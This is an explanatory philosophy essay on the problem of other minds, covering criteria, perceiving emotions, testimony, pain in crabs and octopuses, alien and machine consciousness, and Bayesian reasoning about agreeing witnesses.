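The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1959 that nobody could be in the position from which the argument from analogy starts. He held that one can ascribe experiences to oneself, in the way one does, only if one is prepared to ascribe them to others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruth can think of herself as having experiences only if she can think of others as having them.
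2. She can think of others as having experiences only if she can pick out other subjects of experience.
3. She cannot pick them out if they are pure minds, with nothing but experiences to distinguish them.
4. So she must think of them, and of herself, as beings that have both bodies and experiences.

Strawson called such beings persons. He thought that the concept of a person was basic, not built by adding the concept of a mind to the concept of a body. *Strawson's Concept of Person* explains that we ascribe experiences to other people based on their behaviour, but to ourselves without observing our own. Strawson thought that anyone who understands "is in pain" must understand both uses, so Ruth can't first master the phrase in her own case and then wonder whether to extend it to others.

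A person can have a concept that applies to nothing, such as the concept of a unicorn. So Ruth could be prepared to ascribe pain to others and still not know that any of them feels it. Strawson added in a footnote that his main point was "a purely logical one", which is that a description must make sense when applied to a range of individuals, though it need not be true of them. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. The sceptic can also meet the requirement about picking people out. Ruth can pick out Daniel as whoever has the experiences connected with his body, and then ask whether anyone has them.

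Those who think Strawson's argument rules out this question also rely on the idea that behaviour is more than a sign of experience. They have to explain what more it is without reducing pain to wincing and crying out, which would be behaviourism.

### Criteria

In *The Blue Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. A symptom is something that experience has shown to accompany a condition. If doctors define a disease by the presence of a certain bacillus, the bacillus is the criterion, and a sore throat may be a symptom. Later philosophers used "criterion" for behaviour that the meaning of a word ties to a mental state, even though the behaviour can occur without the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of itching, which is, among other things, being disposed to scratch. If someone thought it a mere discovery that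 people with itches tend to scratch, we would doubt that they knew what "itch" meant. But a person can scratch without itching, or itch and keep still.

If wincing and crying out are criteria of pain, the meaning of "pain" itself seems to entitle Ruth to say that Daniel is in pain when he winces, without an analogy or a theory. Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, doubts that this can defeat the sceptic. Philosophers usually hold both that recognising a criterion can give sceptic-proof knowledge and that further information can always overturn the claim. If Ruth sees Daniel wince and claims to know he is in pain, but an hour later he admits that he was teasing her, then the criteria were met and yet she did not know he was in pain, because he wasn't. If knowing takes more than seeing that the criteria are met, she has to say what else it takes. She doesn't need the criteria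 if she can recognise the fact of his pain itself, and if she can't, she needs a reason to think that they are a good guide to it. Wright imagines people whose convention is to predict a dry March whenever snowdrops appear by the end of January, which would be hard to distinguish from a superstition.

Wright answers the objection that the rules for asserting and withdrawing "He is in pain" exhaust its meaning, leaving no further fact to reach. Wright contrasts assertion with chess, where a player may properly advance a bishop while fully expecting to have to retreat it. Ruth is entitled to tell a nurse that Daniel is in pain only if she expects that nothing will turn up to show otherwise, since the nurse will act on what she says. A sceptic can ask why the evidence she has now makes that expectation reasonable. Wright therefore thinks that a form of scepticism is "endemic in the very nature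 of assertion".

The question is now easier, however, because Ruth only has to get from present evidence to later evidence, not from something outer to something inner. She knows that most people who burn themselves and wince don't turn out to be pretending. The difficulty is with the thick problem. A perfect automaton would never reveal that it was one, so no later evidence would overturn the claim that it was in pain. Anyone who thinks that the rules exhaust the meaning of "pain" has to accept that the automaton is in pain or deny that there is any fact about it. Few people find either answer believable.

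McDowell avoids this result by denying that criteria can be met when the claim is false. On his view, if Daniel is only teasing, the criterion for pain merely seems to be met. If he is in pain, his wince expresses it, and Ruth could not have the experience she does if he were not in pain. Her ability to recognise pain is fallible, but when it works, it gives her a conclusive reason, as seeing a cup does according to disjunctivists.

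The two cases look the same to Ruth. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that McDowell's reply to the sceptic rests on an inconsistent set of premises. McDowell has to grant that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, because he tries to stop the sceptic from inferring from this that genuine experiences give no better reason. But if genuine experiences give Ruth a conclusive reason that illusory ones do not, it is hard to see why she can't use this difference to tell them apart. McDowell's defenders have to explain how she could have the reason without being able to tell that she has it.

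Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor raised a different objection in 1965. Followers of Wittgenstein had argued that if we can tell from behaviour that someone is in pain, either the behaviour is a criterion of pain or we have found that the two go together. Since nobody can observe another person's pain separately from their behaviour, it seemed that behaviour had to be a criterion. Chihara and Fodor pointed out a third possibility, that the "simplicity, plausibility and predictive adequacy" of a whole explanatory system can justify applying a word. Physicists use this kind of reasoning to detect particles they can't observe, though "particle" doesn't mean a track in a detector. Chihara and Fodor agreed that children don't learn about minds by introspection, but thought that children learn, among other things, to explain what people do by what they think and feel.

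This refutes the argument that there must be criteria, but not the claim that there are some. It also leaves Ruth relying on inference to the best explanation, which has the difficulty Melnyk found. An explanatory system can give her reason to believe that Daniel has some inner state that makes him wince, but not that it hurts as hers does.

### Seeing that someone is angry

We often say we can see that someone is angry or in pain. The German philosopher Max Scheler wrote in 1913 that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing. Other philosophers find it equally obvious that nobody has ever seen a feeling.

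Dretske offered a way to accept both claims. Someone can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, and see that a man is wealthy without seeing his wealth. In the same way, he thought, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger. She does this if he would not look angry to her unless he were. Tom's scowl may meet this condition for his wife, who knows him well, but not for a stranger who can't tell his anger from concentration.

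In *Other Minds Are Neither Seen Nor Inferred*, Westfall agrees that experience does not present mental states, but holds that it often gives beliefs about them immediate justification. He argues that this explains why philosophers' intuitions conflict, since some notice that we don't infer anger and conclude that we see it, while others notice that we don't see it and conclude that we infer it. He adds that if we simply saw anger, it would be hard to explain why people find doubts about minds more gripping than doubts about dogs or cups.

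Susanna Siegel has suggested an argument that we can see other people's mental states. Suppose you meet a people who make an unfamiliar face, and you gradually learn that it expresses doubt. The face then seems to look different to you, perhaps because you now see the doubt in it. Westfall replies that you may instead be attending to different features of the face, or feeling differently about the person, who now needs convincing. But a driver who sees that the fuel gauge reads empty also forms a belief at once, and his justification depends partly on what he knows about gauges. Westfall has to explain why Ruth's justification does not depend in the same way on what she knows about faces.

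García Rodríguez argues in *How emotions are perceived* that we have complete perceptual access to emotions in their expression. He compares this to perceiving a Gestalt, a pattern that we take in as a whole, rather than to seeing a solid object. The correction is useful because "seeing anger" sounds absurd if anger must have a far side hidden from view, as a cup does. But it leaves open whether the whole that we perceive includes the feeling or only the bodily part of the emotion.

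Scheler and other phenomenologists, who try to describe experience as we live it, went further than Dretske. Scheler called other people's bodies "a field of expression for their experiences". When Ruth sees a child crying, she might see only a contorted face, or she might see that the child is distressed and remain indifferent, or she might see the distress and respond with sympathy. Scheler thought that seeing the distress is already a way of grasping the child's feeling and that sympathy is something more. Maurice Merleau-Ponty also thought that we perceive grief or anger in a person's conduct, face and hands. But he thought that if Daniel is angry, Ruth's awareness of the anger differs from Daniel's, because he lives through it while she sees it displayed.

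Edith Stein, a student of Edmund Husserl, thought Scheler had overstated how easily we can know other people. She held that we know others through empathy, which is direct, like perception, but presents its object differently. Ruth is aware of Daniel's pain as his, so her awareness is always distinct from what he feels. This answers the worry that directly perceiving his pain would make it hers, as Ayer said telepathy would. But it also means that through empathy she doesn't learn everything about what his pain is like.

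### Pretence and the perfect automaton

Pretence is a problem for all these accounts, but it does not refute them. On Dretske's account, Ruth does not see that Daniel is in pain if he often fakes it, since he might then look pained without being in pain. If he rarely fakes it, she may see that he is in pain. García Rodríguez and the phenomenologists hold that she can misperceive an expression, just as she can misread a word.

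But some philosophers think that pretenders can express feelings they don't have. Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, argues that a contented actor playing an angry character only seems to express anger, because expressing a state partly consists in having it at the time. He borrows a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a liar's words can express *the* thought that it is raining, because that is what they mean, but not *her* thought, because she doesn't think it is raining. If Parrott is right, Daniel is in pain whenever his wince expresses pain. But the sceptic can then ask Ruth how she knows that the wince expresses pain.

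Parrott answers that we can recognise genuine expressions, and that deceivers exploit this ability. Harmless hoverflies have evolved to look like wasps because pigeons and other predators recognise wasps and avoid them. If predators could not recognise wasps, the imitation would not protect the hoverflies. Similarly, pretending to be in pain works only because people can recognise real pain. This is a good reply to someone who argues from occasional pretence to general doubt. It also explains how predators can have an ability to recognise wasps even though they sometimes mistake hoverflies for them.

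It is a weaker reply to the suggestion that everyone except Ruth is an automaton. Imitations need an original, but Ruth's own winces could be the original if someone had built the other bodies to behave as hers does. Parrott's appeal to how our abilities developed also assumes that there were other people with feelings for our ancestors to recognise.

On Dretske's account, what Ruth knows depends on what Daniel is. If he is an ordinary man who has burned his hand, then without the pain he would still have been an ordinary man, but he would have looked calm, so she sees that he is in pain. If he is an automaton, he would look pained without feeling anything, so she does not see that he is in pain. Dretske accepted that she cannot know that he has a mind, and thought that we presume it. He was interested in how we know what other people feel, not in refuting solipsism. But Ruth would then know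 that Daniel is in pain without knowing that he feels anything, which is about as strange as knowing that she has a hand without knowing that she isn't a handless brain in a vat.

Quassim Cassam tries to avoid this result by combining Dretske with McDowell. He agrees that Ruth sees that Daniel is in pain without seeing the pain, but holds that the wince reveals the pain rather than just reliably indicating it. She can therefore know both what Daniel feels and that he is a being who feels. But an automaton would wince in the same way, so Ruth would be learning from the wince itself that it is not a perfect fake. Vogel's burglar alarm is a reason to doubt that she can learn this so easily.

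The phenomenologists would object that the question assumes we start out alone and then discover other people. Merleau-Ponty held that I find myself "already situated and involved in a physical and social world". This seems right as a description of experience, and it explains why Ruth never wonders whether Daniel has a mind while she is talking to him. But if Daniel were an automaton, he would still seem to her to be a companion. The way he appears to her can support the belief that he feels something only if she may trust appearances without first ruling out that they are misleading, as Pryor and Huemer claim we may when we see a cup.

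### Hearing it from Daniel

The simplest way for Ruth to find out what Daniel feels is to ask him. A wince may show that he is hurt, but only he can tell her that he is thinking about Manchester. Gomes argues in *Testimony and Other Minds* that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge of other people's minds, meaning it doesn't depend on a prior source such as perception or inference.

Many philosophers have thought that we must know that other people have minds before we can learn from what they tell us. H. H. Price argued in 1938 that communication is a relation between minds, so if Ruth has reason to think Daniel is communicating with her, she must already have reason to believe in a mind other than her own. Cassam makes the same point. Gomes accepts that Ruth can learn from Daniel's words only if she knows that he is a thinker, but denies that she must know this independently of what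 he tells her. When he says he is tired, his words give her reason to believe both that he is tired and that he thinks. Gomes compares this to seeing a pig in the garden, from which someone can learn both that there is a pig there and that they are seeing and not dreaming.

Paul Faulkner objects to this comparison with perception. Someone's report about the weather in Manchester doesn't reveal the weather as sight does, and we could always find out about it in another way. Gomes replies that reports about the speaker's own mind are different, because they do seem to reveal it, and without them we would know very little about what people think, hope or imagine. On this view, it also doesn't matter that testimony only passes on what the speaker already knows. If all love affairs took place behind closed doors, everyone else could learn about them only through gossip and boasting, though the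 lovers would know in another way.

Parrott grants that this argument succeeds if testimony works like perception, but he thinks testimony doesn't work that way. If his neighbour Sue says, "I feel frustrated with the Council," she may be joking, practising a part or quoting somebody. He can't learn from her words that she is frustrated unless he recognises that she means to inform him, and she doesn't usually tell him that. On this view, which comes from Richard Moran, telling someone something means assuring them of it, which works only if the hearer understands the speaker's intention. Parrott concludes that testimony depends on a more fundamental ability to know people's minds from their expressive behaviour, including speech.

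He seems to be right about the order, but testimony still has some value against the thick problem. A hypothesis about Daniel's mind can explain, among other things, his detailed reports about his memories and moods. But Ruth can't treat those reports as settling the matter, because an automaton that behaved exactly like Daniel would say the same things.

In *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, Gomes suggests that expressions may give us a way of knowing that is neither perception nor evidence. He starts from J. L. Austin's example, in which pig-like marks on the ground and buckets of pig food are evidence that a pig is nearby. When the pig walks into view, it settles the question rather than adding to the evidence. If a wince that expresses pain also settles the question, Ruth may know that Daniel is in pain without seeing the pain or collecting evidence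 for it. But this explains her knowledge only if she can recognise an expression of pain, which the sceptic disputes.

### Acknowledgement and doubt

Perhaps the problem of other minds lies in the demand for knowledge. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell held that criteria can establish what something is, but not that it exists. When a person pretends to be in pain, his behaviour makes it a pretence of pain rather than boredom, but leaves open whether he feels anything. Cavell therefore did not use criteria to refute the sceptic. He thought the sceptic had a genuine concern but mistook it for a lack of knowledge.

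Cavell's alternative was acknowledgement, which is something we do. He drew on Wittgenstein's remark "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." If Daniel burns his hand and Ruth carries on drinking her tea, she may know that he is in pain, but she has failed to acknowledge it. Cavell also pointed out that if there is a problem about how Ruth knows Daniel, there is equally one about how he knows her. He suspected that the sceptic is afraid of not being understood and projects this fear onto other people, as if their minds were hidden. Ruth then has a responsibility to express herself, since Daniel can acknowledge only what she lets him see.

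This describes much of what goes wrong between people better than talk of evidence does. But finding a motive for a doubt doesn't show that the doubt is mistaken. Ruth could also take the same attitude towards a very convincing doll, and acknowledgement is appropriate only if there is someone to acknowledge.

Cavell's view suggests that doubting whether Daniel has a mind could be a moral failing as well as an intellectual one. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong the person it is about. If you have given up drinking and a friend concludes that you have started again, you may feel that the friend owes you an apology for thinking so. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that beliefs can wrong people, though it allows that such beliefs may be objectionable for other reasons. If beliefs can wrong people, perhaps doubts can too, including an external-world sceptic's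 doubt that her own family and friends exist.

In *External‐World Skepticism and the New Ethics of Belief*, Fritz defends the sceptic against this charge. He argues that what we owe people depends on what we are in a position to know. If you have no reason to believe that you have an uncle, you have no obligation to visit him in hospital. Likewise, he argues, nobody is morally obliged to avoid a well-grounded sceptical doubt.

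Fritz's defence covers only well-grounded doubts, so the moral question can't be settled before the philosophical one. If Ruth has good reason to believe Daniel has a mind, the defence does not cover her doubt. It also does not show that a sceptic may treat people as if they felt nothing. The uncle nobody has mentioned gives you no reason to act, but Ruth has seen Daniel's hand jerk back from the cup. If she suspends judgment about whether he is in pain, she allows that he may be, and that possibility is already a reason to turn on the cold tap.

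## Animals, aliens and machines

Suppose that Ruth also has a live crab in the kitchen. If it struggles when it touches a hot pan, she may wonder whether it feels anything like what Daniel felt. Her case for his pain drew on several similarities between them. He behaves as she does when she is hurt, injuries affect what he does next much as they affect her, his nerves and brain are like hers, and they share ancestors. Because Daniel resembles her in all these ways, she never had to decide how much each similarity was worth. She does have to decide with the crab, which resembles her more in some of these ways than in others.

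### Pain in crabs and octopuses

Most animals have nerve cells that respond to damage and can trigger a reflex, such as pulling a limb away. Biologists call this nociception, and it may involve no feeling. To find evidence that crabs feel pain, researchers therefore look for behaviour that a reflex would not explain.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, and a crab without a shell is easy prey. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which researchers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one, the shocks grew stronger by a volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. When the water had no added smell, 95 per cent of the crabs left their shells, but only 41 per cent left when it smelled of a predator. In another, crabs in a preferred kind of shell stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, compared with 15 volts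 for crabs in a less preferred kind. Elwood argues that a reflex would not depend on the smell or the shell, so the crabs were weighing the shock against what they would lose by leaving. He calls such trade-offs consistent with pain but not proof of it.

Some of the evidence is less clear. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, put 60 shore crabs one at a time in a lit tank with a dark shelter and shocked some each time they entered the shelter. Over 20 trials, the crabs avoided the shelter most when the shock was strong and the light dim. But in dim light, even crabs that were never shocked came to use the shelter less, perhaps because they disliked being lifted out.

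Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, doubt that responses of this kind require feeling. They collected examples of what plants, severed spinal cords, animals without the upper part of the brain, and people unaware of a stimulus can do. When injured, a rat without its upper brain licks or bites the place, cries out and tries to escape, then goes back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. Its appetite for sugar depends on how hungry it is. A rat's severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks. A sceptic could therefore grant that a fish does all these things and still hold that it is not sentient.

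Mason and Lavery think that animals would give better evidence of awareness by showing abilities that people seem to lack when they respond to things without awareness. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say that they cannot see certain objects, yet they can reach for one with their fingers the right distance apart. They cannot do this if they have to wait two seconds after the object has gone. Perhaps holding something in mind requires awareness, in which case an animal that can do so is more likely to be aware.

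This is a good reason not to rely much on any single response, but it does not show that crabs feel nothing. Ruth pulls her hand off a hot cup by reflex, and the hand also hurts. If a response is about as likely without feeling as with it, Bayes' rule implies that seeing it should hardly change our minds. Mason and Lavery also have to assume that a rat without its upper brain feels nothing, which is a conclusion about another mind. They admit they cannot be certain of it.

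Tests with drugs have a similar weakness. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it, but morphine did not reduce these responses. Perhaps the crabs were not in pain, or perhaps pain in crabs depends on a different chemistry. Even if morphine had reduced the responses, that would not have proved the crabs were in pain, because morphine also weakens the tail reflex of rats with severed spinal cords.

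In one experiment, researchers injected weak acid into an octopus's arm and confined the animal to the end of a tank that it had previously preferred. Several hours later it avoided that end. They gave other octopuses the acid at their preferred end, then a local anaesthetic before a stay at the other end, which the octopuses came to prefer. The researchers concluded that relief from pain had been rewarding. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Schnell and colleagues that the experiment lacked a necessary control group. The octopuses may have spent more time at the other end only because they were avoiding the place where they had the acid.

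Anatomy can help show where in the body a response comes from. According to *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018), octopuses that have lost the upper part of the brain can no longer learn to reject objects that give them a shock. This learning therefore depends on the brain and not only on the nerves in the arm, but that does not settle whether the octopus feels the shock. Some researchers deny that fish feel pain, on the grounds that fish lack the six-layered cortex that mammals have. Birds lack it too. Mason and Lavery also point out that even if we knew that a certain kind of brain was enough for consciousness, we would not know whether a brain with 90 per cent of its features was conscious.

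Common ancestry gives Ruth a reason to extend her inference to a chimpanzee or a dog, using the same common-cause argument that Sober applied to human beings. It helps much less with octopuses, whose complex nervous systems evolved independently of ours. If an octopus has feelings, they may well have evolved separately too, so Ruth has to rely mainly on what it does and how its brain works.

### Combining analogy and explanation

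Ruth's best argument that Daniel feels pain combined her knowledge of her own pain with the simplicity of supposing that he feels it too. In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik argue that we need a similar combination for animals and other beings unlike ourselves, because neither analogy nor inference to the best explanation is enough alone.

Suppose someone says that consciousness best explains what an octopus does. Our reasons for connecting such behaviour with consciousness come from human beings, so it would be circular to assume that the connection also holds in octopuses. Analogy avoids this circle because it starts from observed similarities between octopuses and people. But there are also many differences, and analogy alone does not tell us which of them matter. Finding a motor and a box of tissues in one car is a reason to expect motors, but not tissues, in the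 other cars on the freeway. We therefore need a reason to think that consciousness is like the motor and depends on something that people and octopuses share. Negro and Mudrik think that any such reason will appeal to simplicity or to fit with the rest of our knowledge, which are the usual marks of a good explanation.

They call their combined form of reasoning analogical abduction, "abduction" being another name for inference to the best explanation. For an octopus it runs roughly as follows:

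1. Human beings have certain observable features, such as patterns of behaviour or brain activity.
2. Octopuses have certain observable features.
3. The two sets of features are similar in relevant ways.
4. We have good models that explain how these features are connected with consciousness in human beings.
5. If octopuses are conscious, their features could be connected with consciousness in the same way.
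6. This hypothesis is better than any other.
7. So octopuses are probably conscious.

The connection in the fourth step can take two forms. If the evidence is behaviour, the model usually treats consciousness as one of its causes, so the inference goes from effect to cause. If the evidence is a process in the brain, consciousness does not cause the process, so the inference goes from the process to the consciousness it would explain. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the example of feeling how cold it is outside and inferring that the car will not start, since the cold would explain the failure. Similarly, on a theory that identifies consciousness with feedback loops in the sensory areas of the brain, finding such loops in an animal is a reason to think it conscious.

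Negro and Mudrik accept that nobody knows how much similarity is enough. They also accept that, without an established theory of consciousness, the argument is weak in the technical sense that it justifies treating an animal's consciousness as a hypothesis worth testing, but not yet accepting it as true. They think this may still be enough for deciding how to protect animals. Mason and Lavery similarly treat fish as sentient in their own work, though they are not convinced that fish are.

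A critic can object more strongly to the sixth step, which depends on whether "the octopus is conscious" is a better hypothesis than "the octopus does the same things without consciousness". Mason and Lavery's examples show how much an animal can do without consciousness. Similarity makes the first hypothesis worth considering, but is not enough to make it the better one. The argument is also weakest for the animals least like Ruth, where she most needs it, because her knowledge of human beings gives less support to the third and fifth steps. Still, Negro and Mudrik show that a better account of which features matter in people would strengthen the case.

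### Is similar behaviour enough?

Mill's argument from analogy relied on similar bodies as well as similar behaviour. In *Two Dimensionalism about Other Minds* (2025), Schwitzgebel asks whether we need both. At one point Mill seems to think that similar causes and effects are enough, because "no other force need be supposed" between them than a feeling like his own. Ned Block thinks that physiology may matter as well, since for all we know only "meat machines" can be conscious. Schwitzgebel uses "two-dimensionalism" for the view that a person may infer experiences like her own only in beings similar to her in both body and behaviour.

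Babies have bodies like ours but behave very differently. Doctors once doubted that they felt pain and did not regularly give them anaesthetics. Schwitzgebel thinks this doubt was misplaced, because babies' physiology and the causes and effects of their pain responses are like ours. Brain organoids, clusters of human brain cells grown in the laboratory, are made of material like ours but do almost nothing. A robot that talked and acted as we do would be made of different material.

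Behaviour alone can mislead, which is a reason to require a similar body as well. Helton's look-up-table people, for example, behave like us but have no thoughts or feelings. But Ruth then has to say how similar the body must be. A crab has nerve cells but no cortex, and she cannot tell from human beings alone whether what matters is the cortex, the nerve cells or something else in the body. If she demands too much similarity, she will have to doubt whether any creature from another planet could be conscious, however it behaved.

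### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, think that such doubt would be unreasonable. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they define these terms without assuming that it is conscious. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

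1. Behaviourally sophisticated beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, which is about once per billion galaxies.
2. Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not specially privileged among them.
3. If only we and a few others were conscious, we would be specially privileged.
4. So we should assume that consciousness is not rare among them.

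The second premise extends cosmologists' assumption that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. The conclusion allows many exceptions, since even if only 10 per cent of such beings were conscious, we would not need great luck to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore add that if some of these beings lacked consciousness, we should expect a striking difference between them and the rest. We may then assume that a sophisticated alien is conscious unless we find such a difference, for example that it cannot learn flexibly or is made of solid wood.

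The most serious objection is that only conscious beings can find that they are conscious, so they would find this however rare they were. For example, if you are dealt a royal flush, you may suspect that someone has arranged the cards. But if the dealer tells players about their hands only when they hold a royal flush, you should not be surprised to hear that you have one. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that if only conscious beings count as observers, the principle cannot tell us whether aliens in general are conscious. They reply that we can count any behaviourally sophisticated being as an observer. This makes the argument work, but it seems to be a choice of definition, and a critic can ask why Ruth should think of herself as a random member of that larger group.

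The same reasoning could apply to other people. Ruth would be strangely lucky if she were the only conscious person among billions who behave as she does. This reply to solipsism is attractive but faces the same objection, because if she were the only one, nobody else would be conscious to notice their own bad luck. It seems safer for her to rely on the simplicity of a law that connects similar brains with similar experiences. She cannot rely on that law for aliens whose bodies work differently.

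Schwitzgebel and Pober extend their argument to simpler life by proposing that if we may regard a kind of animal on Earth as conscious, we may also regard similar creatures elsewhere as conscious. Ruth would have to decide whether crabs are conscious before she could apply this to crab-like aliens.

### Mimics

Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend the same default to robots that imitate us. The viceroy butterfly evolved to look like the toxic monarch because of how predators react to the monarch's pattern, so the viceroy's pattern is poor evidence that it is toxic. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in the same sense. Its makers had it say "hello" because children would recognise the greeting, but the toy does not intend to greet anybody.

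They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also mimics at their core. Developers first train such a model to match text that people have written. If people had written different things about the same world, the model would have learned to write different things too. People who write about their feelings normally have them, but a system that matches their words need not have them. By contrast, a child who copies the word "hungry" normally later uses it because she is hungry.

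This removes one reason for believing that a machine is conscious, but it does not show that any machine lacks consciousness. It also does not imply that biological material is special, since an alien that evolved to mimic conscious beings would deserve the same suspicion. If a robot and an alien were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. But because we don't know what matters, Schwitzgebel and Pober think that how each came to behave as it does should affect whether we believe it is conscious.

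A defender of machine consciousness can reply that imitating a capacity sometimes produces the capacity itself. The obvious way to behave over a long period as if one had a good memory is to have one. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this, and add that some training rewards models for correct answers or for reaching a goal, not for resembling people. They think the early training still explains most of what makes current models seem like us. Their argument applies less strongly to a system the more its behaviour comes from dealing successfully with the world.

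### The traditional replies applied to machines

Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, grant that analogy and inference to the best explanation can establish that other people and some animals are conscious. They provisionally conclude that neither these replies nor the others they consider could establish that any current kind of AI system is conscious.

Mill's analogy is weak for a conversational program, because the program can run on many machines at once and no part of its hardware is known to be connected with consciousness. Its conversation resembles ours, but its designers meant it to, so consciousness is not the best explanation of what it says. A statistical model trained on an enormous amount of human text would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

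The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness in machines. Developers would keep a system from learning about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. If it understood the questions easily, it would presumably be drawing on its own experience. Babic and Wilson object that ordinary language is full of references to consciousness. They argue that even common words such as "self" imply it, and that removing every such reference would leave too little text to train a capable system.

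Another approach is to check whether a machine has the processes that scientific theories of consciousness describe. Babic and Wilson reply that all the evidence for these theories comes from humans and other animals. Even if a process accompanies consciousness in living brains, it may not be enough on its own, because it may have to take place in a brain.

This is a fair warning, but it also threatens a conclusion that Babic and Wilson accept. The evidence for the theories starts from people who can report their experiences, and an octopus's brain is very different from a person's. To extend a theory to the octopus and not to the machine, Babic and Wilson need a reason to think that being made of nerve cells matters more than the other differences. They say that the two must be "relevantly similar", but since she looked at the crab, Ruth has been trying to find out which similarities are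 relevant.

Babic and Wilson do not conclude that machines lack consciousness. Human beings may not be the only model for it, and if a machine were aware of its own experience, that awareness would outweigh any argument we could make from the outside. But the machine could not easily pass this knowledge on to Ruth, because a machine without experience could have learned to say the same words.

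## Checking experience against other people

People who doubt what they see usually ask someone else. Philosophers call this testing of one's own experience against other people's reports intersubjective checking. It is the most familiar way to find out whether something is really there, but Ruth has not yet been able to use it.

### A dog on the lawn

Suppose Ruth looks out of the kitchen window and sees a large red dog on the lawn. She has slept badly and started a new medicine, so she suspects a hallucination. She asks three people, one at a time, what is on the lawn, and each answers that there is a dog. Suppose that each of them would report a dog with probability 0.9 if one were there and 0.1 if the lawn were empty, and that none of them influences the others. Then

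P(three reports | dog) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

P(three reports | hallucination) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The reports are 729 times as probable if there was a dog as they are if Ruth hallucinated it. Even if she had thought a hallucination 100 times as probable as a dog before hearing them, she should now think a dog about seven times as probable as a hallucination.

Asking Daniel helped her much more than looking out of the window three more times would have, because whatever made her see a dog the first time would probably have done so again. Going out and trying to stroke it would have been better than looking again, but a drug that disturbs her sight may disturb her touch as well, while leaving Daniel's eyes unaffected. Other people are useful as a check because their mistakes have different causes from hers. She still has to hear Daniel's answer correctly and be willing to believe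 him, unlike the stroke patients who insist that they can see or move when everyone around them knows otherwise.

Suppose instead that Ruth is a brain in a vat, and that the computer simulates the lawn, the dog and the three witnesses just as they would behave in reality. If each simulated witness reports a simulated dog with probability 0.9, the probability that Ruth hears three such reports is again 0.729. The reports are therefore equally probable whether the dog is real or simulated, so they don't favour either hypothesis, and questioning a thousand more witnesses wouldn't change that. A sceptic could suppose that the computer always makes the witnesses agree. The reports would then slightly favour the vat, but this more specific hypothesis would have a lower prior probability.

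Checking with other people therefore works very well against local sceptical hypotheses that leave the witnesses unaffected, such as the hypothesis that a drug is affecting only Ruth, but it does nothing against a hypothesis that also accounts for the witnesses' testimony. Such a hypothesis need not involve a brain in a vat. Ruth could be having an ordinary dream in which three people assure her that the dog is real.

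### When agreement counts

The figure of 729 depends on the witnesses being independent and on each report being evidence by itself. If only Daniel looked out of the window and the other two repeated what he said, they would have done so whether or not there was a dog, and the three reports together would favour the dog by only 9 to 1. If the witnesses tossed coins to decide what to say, each would be as likely to report a dog when there was none as when there was one. Each report would then have a factor of 1, and so would any number of them combined.

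Many witnesses can together provide strong evidence even if each is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. If each reports a dog with probability 0.55 when there is one and 0.45 when there isn't, fifty independent reports of a dog favour there being one by more than 22,000 to 1.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis noticed in 1946 that even unreliable witnesses can provide strong evidence when they independently tell the same story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his explanation that a false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, so false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one. Suppose the dog has a number between 1 and 1,000 on its collar. Four people tell Ruth the number, but each has only a one in a hundred chance of having read it and otherwise picks a number at random. If all four give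 the same number, the probability that it is right is about 94 per cent.

Lewis insisted that each report must have at least a little credibility to begin with. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth, even if no report was credible by itself. He was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so he hoped that beliefs with no justification of their own could gain it by agreeing with one another.

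Olsson (2002) sides with Lewis in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, and his proof for two witnesses is short. Let A be the claim that there is a dog, and E₁ and E₂ the two witnesses' reports of it.

1. Neither report is credible by itself, so P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
2. By Bayes' rule, each report is then equally probable whether A is true or false.
3. The reports are independent, so once it is settled whether A is true, one report makes the other neither more nor less probable. The probability of getting both is therefore the product of their separate probabilities.
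4. So the probability of getting both reports is also the same whether A is true or false.
5. So P(A | E₁ and E₂) = P(A).

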